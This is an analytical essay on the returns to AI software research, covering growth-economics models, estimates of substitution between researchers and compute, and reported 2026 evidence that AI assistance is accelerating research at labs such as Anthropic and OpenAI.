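Recent estimates suggest that doubling every input to AI software research makes the software roughly twice as efficient, so it needs half as much compute for the same result. The uncertainty is wide, from well under one doubling of efficiency to about four. Doubling the number of researchers without giving them more compute should improve efficiency less, but nobody has yet reliably measured how much less.

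### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of progress = θ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. For AI software, A usually measures how efficiently the software uses compute. The exponents λ and φ determine how much progress extra research effort produces.

λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some of them repeat what others are doing.

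φ describes how past progress affects the next step. Better tools and known results make new discoveries easier, but researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first. If these effects cancel, φ is 0 and a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year. That amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so percentage growth slows. A fixed team can keep up a constant percentage rate only if φ is 1.

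Suppose technology is improving at 10% a year and λ is 0.75. Doubling the number of researchers immediately multiplies that rate by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, which makes it 16.8%. The table shows the level of technology after ten years with the original team and with the doubled team, if technology starts at 1 and neither team grows during that time.

| φ | Technology, original team | Technology, doubled team | Yearly growth, original team | Yearly growth, doubled team |
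|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 10% | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.3% | 3.9% |

With φ at −1, the doubled team's growth rate is 68% higher at the start but only 16% higher after ten years, because that team has used up more of the easy ideas. The doubled team still reaches a level of 1.7 in 5.9 years, while the original team takes ten. As long as neither team grows, the doubled team reaches any given level in 59% of the time the original team needs, whatever φ is, because a lower φ lengthens both times in the same proportion.

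In practice effort grows. If it grows at a steady rate and φ is below 1, technology eventually grows at a steady rate too:

growth of technology = λ/(1 − φ) × growth of effort

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) measures the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times technology doubles each time effort doubles. Economists can estimate it without knowing λ and φ separately, by dividing technology's growth rate by effort's. But the fraction alone doesn't show how quickly extra effort speeds up progress. Returns are 1 if λ is 1 and φ is 0, and also if both are 0.5. A sudden doubling of effort immediately doubles the speed of progress in the first case, but raises it by only 41% in the second.

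### Ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found research productivity falling everywhere they looked. In their best-known example, computer chips, keeping density doubling every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would now need 36 years for each doubling. Research productivity for chips has fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

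The whole economy shows the same pattern. The effective number of US researchers grew by 4.3% a year, the rate Davidson uses for a typical field, and so doubled about every 16 years. Economic growth did not speed up, so growth per researcher must have fallen by about 4% a year or more.

Extra research on chips has produced large gains even though research productivity has fallen. If productivity falls 6.8% a year, effort has to double about every ten years to keep progress steady, and density doubles five times in that period. Returns are therefore about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort yields about five doublings of density. In the economy as a whole, income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year, and each doubling of research has come with about half a doubling of income. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but a doubling of effort has produced about ten times as many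 doublings in chips.

The record of other fields therefore doesn't settle what returns to expect in AI, but it suggests that φ is below 1. If so, the percentage gains from a constant research effort would shrink over time.

### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for the corresponding figure for software in their Forethought report on research automation. They concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put returns above 1. Most of their evidence comes from Epoch AI's work on how much more efficient particular kinds of program have become.

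| Area | Returns to research effort | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Measures the cost of training a system, not running it |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not compute |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Programs did not use modern neural networks |
| Linear programming (a type of planning problem) | 1.1 | Methods differ from those of modern AI |
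| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 | Methods differ from those of modern AI |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Uses US programming jobs and degrees to measure effort |

Eth and Davidson trust the image recognition figure most. Epoch AI found that efficiency had doubled about every nine months, and measured effort by counting researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning (the use of large neural networks). The bracketed range covers the middle 90% of the estimate's probability, so even for this figure the data do not rule out returns below 1.

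That range also relies on the author count being an accurate measure of research effort. Many people who first published on deep learning after 2012 were presumably already working on computer vision by other methods. If so, the count overstates how fast effort grew, so the true returns are higher. Changes in the average quality of researchers could bias the estimate in either direction.

Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate twice, by up to a factor of two each time. The first increase accounts for improvements that developers make after the main training stage, such as teaching a model to use tools. It rests on an informal estimate by Anthropic that these improvements were contributing about as much as those already counted. The second accounts for new abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture. Its size is a judgment, though a fair one, since customers value new abilities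 more than cheaper versions of old ones. Together the increases give returns of about 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stays fixed and researchers can't run ever more experiments.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a different method to get returns of about 1. They start from an estimate that the training compute language models need for the same performance falls by two-thirds each year, which means efficiency triples. They calculate growth in research effort by averaging the growth of researchers and experimental compute, weighting each by its share of spending. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort also triples each year. Returns are 1 because efficiency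 and effort grow at the same rate.

Other estimates of the efficiency gain give different answers. The table changes only that gain and keeps the assumption that effort triples each year. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
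| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, single figure for all sizes | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Benchmark scores, 2025 estimates | 4- to 8-fold | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The benchmark estimates come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which puts many tests of AI on a common scale. The paper estimates how much extra compute raises scores by comparing models within one of Meta's Llama families, then attributes the improvement that compute can't explain to better algorithms. One of the fourfold estimates has a 95% interval from onefold, meaning no progress, to tenfold, the highest figure in the table.

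All such methods count any improvement that compute can't explain as algorithmic progress, but some of it may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of it does, and AI companies pay for much of that data. If better data did contribute, part of the improvement came from an input that nobody counted as research effort, and the returns to researchers and compute are lower than they look.

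Even large corrections to the efficiency estimates change the yearly rate little. An often-quoted study found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. A critic argued that the researchers who found the best methods also had the most compute, and that correcting for this might cut the total by a factor of ten. Over eleven years, that would lower the average gain only from about 2.5-fold a year to 2-fold.

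The measure of effort matters more. Company headcounts have grown much faster than the field as a whole, which grew about 14% a year by the earlier rough estimate. If researchers across the field are the only input, and efficiency triples each year, returns come out above 8. Few people would expect that doubling the world's AI researchers, with no more chips, would make software 250 times more efficient. The figure is probably so high because growth in compute produced much of the efficiency gain.

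### Progress does not arrive steadily

Dividing growth rates gives the right answer only if progress is steady, and recently it hasn't been. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It traced the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

If the effort figures cover all research, faster progress means that returns are higher than the simple ratio suggests, because the effects of past effort are still building up. But if the figures leave out research that AI systems now do, effort is growing faster than it seems and the ratio overstates returns. Both may be happening at once.

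Research can produce very uneven results. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well successive models predict the company's own computer code after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, and that rapid improvement followed in 2026. An economist who stopped measuring in late 2025 would have concluded that years of growing effort had produced almost no progress.

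That conclusion would have been wrong for two reasons. First, most progress in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. Second, OpenAI attributes the 2026 improvement mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, so some of the earlier effort had not yet produced results. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change may be partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the test used a small amount of text.

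This year's progress may be a poor measure of the returns to this year's hiring. If large improvements take two or three years to emerge, a surge in effort that began in 2025 may have its main effect in 2027 or 2028.

### Researchers or compute?

So far R has stood for research effort as a whole. An AI laboratory combines people, who think of ideas, with compute, which they use to test those ideas. The effect of adding only people depends on how easily people can substitute for compute.

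Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute can replace researchers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like cooks and stoves, if it is below 1.

Take a laboratory that starts with one unit of each input and gets one unit of effort from them. Give the two inputs equal weight and hold compute fixed:

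- If σ is 2, effort is (0.5 × √compute + 0.5 × √researchers)². Researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully. Doubling them raises effort to 1.46 units, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 30.
- If σ is 0.5, effort is 1/(0.5/compute + 0.5/researchers). Doubling the researchers raises effort to 1.33 units, but a hundredfold increase raises it only to 1.98. However many people the laboratory hires, effort never reaches 2.

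Substitution makes little difference to an ordinary round of hiring, since 1.46 and 1.33 are close, but an enormous difference to a hundredfold increase in labor. Human hiring can't produce such an increase soon. AI systems that do research might, which is why most of the debate about σ concerns automation.

When compute and researchers are complements, the scarcer input limits progress, and that input may not be compute. If a laboratory with a σ of 0.5 has a hundred units of compute and one unit of researchers, doubling the researchers almost doubles its effort. AI companies have increased their compute faster than their staff, so on this simple account researchers could be the scarce input.

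The middle case, σ = 1, gives each input a fixed exponent. If laboratories choose their inputs to minimize costs, that exponent equals the input's share of spending. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses US data on research spending to put labor's share at about 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers would raise effort by 62%. But AI research depends unusually heavily on equipment. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, doubling the number of researchers would raise effort by only 26%.

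### Two estimates that disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's staff, wages, computing costs and research compute, then checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to labor. Their estimate of σ, based on 27 yearly observations, was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

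They then allowed for the possibility that larger models might need larger experiments, so that a given amount of compute tests fewer ideas each year as models grow. In this version, the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run on models close in size to its largest. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

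The two versions conflict because they measure the price of an experiment differently. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models use a thousand times more of it. A unit of compute now costs a tenth as much, but a full-size experiment costs a hundred times as much. In both versions, companies spent a falling share of their budgets on wages. If the relevant price is that of a unit of compute, as in the first version, companies were shifting toward an input that was getting cheaper, as one would expect of substitutes. If it is that of a full-size experiment, as in the second, they were paying more and more for an input they couldn't do without.

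With the wider measure of error, the 95% range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and reaches no higher than about 0.7 for the second. These ranges lie on opposite sides of 1, so the answer depends on which model of research is right, and better statistics alone won't resolve that.

The data on research compute, which matter most here, are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant in their data, as they acknowledge, and could badly distort the second estimate. A later estimate by Epoch AI implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year, or 27 times the assumed ratio. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year,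 the estimate of σ would not be affected, but it would be if the true ratio changed over the decade.

There is also some reason to doubt the first estimate, because accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result. That should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Forethought argues that better algorithms also make experiments need less compute, which would ease a shortage of it. But Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms make final training runs more powerful in the same proportion, so if experiments have to keep pace with the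 largest models, the laboratory can't run any more of them than before.

More recent evidence from Anthropic gives some support to those who doubt that compute is a hard limit. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It also saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the following year.

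This doesn't show that extra labor works without extra experiments, because Anthropic's spending on research compute had also grown almost fivefold in a year. METR is not confident in its finding about bottlenecks, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

A laboratory could get a much better answer by running an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labor and compute each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

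### How much progress depends on scale

Compute can also limit progress if better algorithms help mainly in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tests this by removing individual improvements from language models and comparing older and newer designs at different sizes. The older designs include LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, and the newer ones are versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

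Efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest (the first two rows of the table of efficiency estimates). Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of 58-fold and 9,500-fold, so a researcher studying only small models would have missed most of the progress.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute. In the alternative, capability is training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If algorithmic quality and training compute both start at 100, capability is 10,000 in either model. If researchers then raise algorithmic quality to 1,000, capability rises to 100,000 in the usual model. In the alternative, it stays at 10,000 until developers have more compute, because the better algorithms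 only help at larger scales.

If the alternative were close to the truth, extra researchers would mostly be preparing for computers that don't exist yet. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that work on small models.

Results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, suggest that such methods exist. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's 2026 article *METR introduces a new metric*. That is roughly fivefold a year, far above the 1.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. The comparison is imperfect because the contest rewards tuning for one task and one type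 of machine, and because volunteers can borrow ideas that laboratories developed with much more compute.

The contest also provides a rare estimate of how much labor progress takes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. If that figure held throughout, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work by one person. This suggests that a little extra labor can produce large gains on a small problem with cheap experiments.

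### How much sooner would AGI arrive?

The effect on AI timelines depends on λ, σ and whether compute grows along with the number of researchers. Suppose AGI requires a fixed level of technology, which we would reach in 20 years if research effort stayed at its present level. The table shows how many years AGI would take after a sudden, permanent increase in researchers, using the equal weights from the earlier example.

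| Compute | Twice the researchers, λ = 1 | Twice the researchers, λ = 0.5 | Ten times the researchers, λ = 1 | Ten times the researchers, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion | 10 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| Fixed, σ = 2 | 14 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| Fixed and already the bottleneck, σ = 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Extra researchers shorten the wait a lot if they duplicate little of each other's work and either get more compute or don't need it. They shorten it only moderately if λ is low or the inputs are complements, and not at all if every idea needs an experiment that the laboratory can't afford. The table omits φ because φ affects the length of the original wait, which the table fixes at 20 years.

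These savings are too large for a field that is already growing. Doubling effort today gives researchers the resources they would otherwise have had one doubling time later, so it can't bring AGI forward by more than that. The limit is 6.6 years if effort grows 11% a year, and less than eight months if all inputs triple every year.

A lasting increase in the growth rate of effort can save more time. If total effort grows 30% a year instead of 11%, a 20-year wait falls to about 11 years with λ at 1, or 13 with λ at 0.5. A five-year wait falls only to about four, because the faster growth has less time to compound. If φ is low, AGI is further away, so faster growth in effort saves more years.

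Faster growth in the number of researchers has a much smaller effect on its own. Suppose σ is 1, researchers account for a third of research spending, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year either way. Raising the growth rate of researchers from 11% to 30% a year then shortens a ten-year wait by about six months, because nearly all the growth in effort already comes from compute.

When trials in Davidson's forecast are percentage increases in research effort, the returns to that effort affect the forecast only if they differ between AI and the fields used to set the first-trial probability. If returns are twice as high in AI as in those fields, the researcher-year estimate for 2036 rises from 8% to about 12%, and if they are half as high, it falls to about 5%.

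## What changes when AI systems do the research?

AI systems could increase research effort much faster than hiring people can, and evidence from 2026 suggests this has begun. How much sooner AGI arrives as a result depends on how much of the research AI systems can do before they can do all of it.

### An input that earlier technologies lacked

None of the technologies in Davidson's reference classes, such as the atomic bomb, did research that helped complete its own development. A first-trial probability based on those classes therefore leaves out the growth in research effort that comes from AI systems doing research. Adding this growth to the estimate carries very little risk of counting it twice, unlike adding growth in money and staff.

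Computer chips are the closest thing to a precedent for AI improving AI. For decades, engineers have designed new chips with software that runs on older ones. Research productivity in chips fell anyway, so a tool that helps with part of the work doesn't guarantee faster progress. AI could help more than design software does because it might eventually take over all the work, including deciding what to try next.

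Automating research can bring AGI sooner only if it happens before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI is ten years away at today's pace of progress. If AI systems contribute nothing until they are AGI, it still arrives in ten years. If they help earlier, so that the pace doubles with every five years' worth of progress at today's rate, AGI arrives in 5.4 years. If the pace doubles with every ten years' worth, it arrives in 7.2 years.

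### How the feedback models work

Davidson's later model, from 2023, drops the reference classes. It starts from an estimate of the effective compute that AGI would need, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The feedback then has four steps:

1. As effective compute grows, AI systems can do a larger share of the tasks in software and hardware research.
2. Their work adds to research effort, alongside people and the compute used for experiments.
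3. A research equation like the one Jones published turns that effort into more efficient software, with ideas getting harder to find along the way.
4. Better software raises effective compute, so AI can do more of the tasks.

An important input is how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of the tasks than to do 20% of them. A wide gap gives the feedback more time to speed up progress before AGI.

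As a simple case, suppose every piece of research needs every task, and AI does some of the tasks instantly and for free. If those tasks used to take half of researchers' time, researchers can spend that time on the remaining tasks and finish twice as much research. In general, if the automated tasks used to take a fraction f of researchers' time, output per researcher rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 10 when f is 90%.

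The table applies this to an illustrative 10,000-fold gap in effective compute, or four tenfold increases. It uses Forethought's figures for recent growth, which are about 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold for software efficiency. AI speeds up only the growth in software efficiency. In the fourth column, labor has a weight of one-third in research and compute has two-thirds. In the last column, extra labor is fully effective without extra compute.

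| Share of tasks automated | Output per researcher | Months with no automation | Months if labor has a weight of one-third | Months if labor is all that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 1.4 times | 10.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| 40–60% | 2 times | 10.6 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 60–80% | 3.3 times | 10.6 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| 80–100% | 10 times | 10.6 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Total | | 42 | 36 | 24 |

Automation saves about seven months in one case and a year and a half in the other. The savings are modest partly because the largest gains in labor come last, when little progress is left to speed up. The savings would grow in proportion to how much AI must improve between doing a fifth of the research and doing all of it, so a forecaster who thinks this gap is large should expect automation to save more time. The calculation leaves out AI's effect on hardware, which would increase the savings, and the growing difficulty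 of finding ideas, which would reduce them.

Davidson's 2023 model, with the settings he chose, put AGI at around 2040. Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates the compute requirement in the same way but leaves out the effect of AI automating research, had a median of 2050. Automation probably explains some of the ten-year difference, but Davidson and Cotra could also have disagreed about other inputs.

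The forecasting group AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model estimates the requirement from AI's performance instead of from the brain, by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It also allows for slower growth in compute and for AI's contribution to research.

The model treats research as two kinds of skill. Coding lets a laboratory carry out experiments faster, and research taste is the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The model's first stage ends when AI could replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher and the laboratory no longer needs people for research. The third covers what happens after that, including the point at which AI matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

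Better coding helps less and less in this model, because the laboratory soon has more experiments ready to run than it has compute for. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up progress even when compute is fixed. Progress then accelerates without more compute only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The forecasters had to set some of these inputs by intuition.

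The forecasters' assumptions about automation make a large difference to their predictions. In their new model, coding is fully automated three to five years later than in their April 2025 model. They attributed most of the change to how they modeled automation, including smaller speedups before coding is fully automated, and less of it to new data.

### Comparing AI labor with human labor

Forethought makes a broader argument from growth rates. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labor. If human labor grows 4% a year, AI labor grows at least 21-fold, and if human labor grows 5%, AI labor grows at least 26-fold.

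Growth this fast can go unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly start to matter. Suppose AI systems do 1% as much research as people, and AI labor grows 25-fold a year while human effort grows 5%. Total research effort rises by 29% in the first year and almost sixfold in the second.

Starting from the end of 2026, Davidson's researcher-year model requires about 470 more trials to reach a 50% chance of AGI. That would take around 190 years if the number of researchers grows 11% a year, but about seven years if AI labor starts out equal to the labor of all AI researchers and grows 25-fold a year. The seven-year figure is hard to take literally because it requires a six-billion-fold increase in AI labor and treats each unit of that labor as equal to a person's work. But it shows that AI labor could by itself turn a low probability from this model into a high one.

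One objection is that the comparison counts every improvement in AI's quality but ignores improvements in people's tools. The AI figure rises when algorithms improve and when computing gets cheaper. A human researcher counts as one researcher in both 1986 and 2026, although the one in 2026 has search engines, software libraries and a computer that provides about a million times more computation per dollar.

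Accounting for better research tools would narrow the gap between the growth rates of human and AI research labor but not close it. Even if each researcher's output had grown 41% a year, as fast as the value of computer hardware, while the number of researchers grew 5% a year, AI labor growing 25-fold a year would still be growing about 50 times as fast. The 41% assumption also greatly overstates growth in human research, because a researcher with a computer a million times better doesn't do a million times as much research.

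If a million times more computing did not produce a million times more research when people used it, a 25-fold increase in AI labor may not produce 25 times as much research either. Forecasters also have to avoid counting AI assistants twice, once as AI labor and once as tools that make people more productive. Because of these problems, measurements of how fast research is progressing are more useful than estimates of labor.

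### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

The best such measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the eleven-week study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR examined data on unreleased models, training compute and staff numbers, and conducted about fifteen interviews.

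The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which of two successive models marked the change.

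The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would mean the company has sped up less than it appears, or other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does. Based on all the evidence, METR estimates a factor of about two, but would not be surprised if the true value were nearer 1.3 or 3.

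METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the whole speedup is 1.9-fold, AI's share is about 1.7-fold. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the findings, Rodriguez says that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

Outsiders can't check this attribution properly because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

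Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes their finding more credible. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is much easier to see when unreleased models are included, so people who follow only public models could reasonably have missed it.

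Reasoning models are a possible alternative explanation, because a new type of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures. They first appeared in 2024, so they don't easily explain a change in October 2025. But they could explain some of it, because METR's earlier period begins in March 2024 and includes some months of slower progress before reasoning models arrived.

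Index scores also lag behind changes in research speed. METR (2026), in a note on measuring AI agents, explains that capability scores reflect faster research only after it has produced a model. AI systems that started helping with research in September 2026 may therefore have had little effect on the October scores.

### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss also shows faster progress in 2026, but gives less information about the cause. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The measure leaves out progress in the later stages of training, so this figure doesn't establish how much research as a whole sped up.

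OpenAI attributes only a small part of the improvement to automation, but says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. It also thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come at once, as soon as 2027. The argument relies on an analogy with mathematics, where a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 suddenly began producing groundbreaking results. Machine learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, so a similar model might find many of them at once.

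The analogy is reasonable, but a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, while a researcher with a new idea for pretraining has to train models to find out whether it works. OpenAI acknowledges that machine learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. If those experiments have to be large, researchers could have many more ideas than they have the compute to test promptly.

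OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. AI agents in the research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, they had worked fewer hours in total than the humans. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

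These figures show that AI is doing a lot of work, but not how much faster research is going. If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, effort would have quadrupled, and OpenAI doesn't suggest an increase anywhere near that large. Its compute also grew, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Better evidence of a speedup is that fewer researchers now ask other teams for technical help. One team stopped holding help sessions altogether, which suggests that agents are removing a delay.

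### Can researchers judge their own speedup?

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own productivity than METR gives for the company's progress. In interviews and informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

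Such answers can be unreliable. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers thought the tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using them, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to the present, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

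When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). If those developers were the ones who benefited most, the experiment would understate how much AI speeds developers up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It concluded only that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

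An earlier Anthropic survey, which found a fourfold productivity gain, had similar weaknesses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. Someone who finishes a task in a quarter of the time might report a fourfold gain, even if they would not have bothered with the task without AI.

Counting code avoids relying on opinions but has its own difficulties. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's output. A simple version of the argument treats output as code multiplied by other work, each raised to the power of its share of the researcher's time. If coding takes a third of the time,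 eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding takes half the time, it multiplies output by about 2.8.

The estimate assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. That may be too generous, because agents can write long programs for jobs that people would have done with a short one or skipped. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Skill on tasks is a different thing

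Much of the other evidence from 2026 is about what AI can do, and only indirectly about how fast research is going. METR reports that the capabilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Its best-known measure is how long a task, timed by how long a person would need, an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate.

A system that can complete long tasks could save researchers a lot of work, but only if their work resembles the tasks it was tested on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Agents also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when their work is scored automatically. METR's *Notes* summarizes a related study in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that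 passed the automatic tests.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than benchmarks imply, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts predicted. This is a good reason not to infer research speed directly from benchmark results. It doesn't refute METR's findings at Anthropic, because an AI assistant can speed up research without finishing long tasks alone.

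Tests of AI on open-ended research problems have also given modest results, at least with the models of mid-2026. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a program that volunteers had already sped up many times. The Decoder reports that two of them made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. The best model was cheaper than human labor only up to a budget of about $3,300. The contest's organizer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable, but many weren't very original.

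### The tasks that AI can't do

Coding is only part of research, so even a very large speedup in coding may have a small effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast raised overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 or 1.2. The speedup shrinks at each step from engineering to overall progress. The following numbers are illustrative, but they give about the same result:

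1. Engineering takes three-quarters of researchers' time. If it goes 1.6 times as fast, they finish their work 1.39 times as fast.
2. Better algorithms require compute as well as labor. With a weight of 0.6 on labor, algorithms improve 1.39^0.6, or 1.22 times as fast.
3. Algorithms account for 70% of AI progress, and more training compute and data for the rest. Overall progress is then 1 + 0.7 × 0.22, or 1.15 times as fast.

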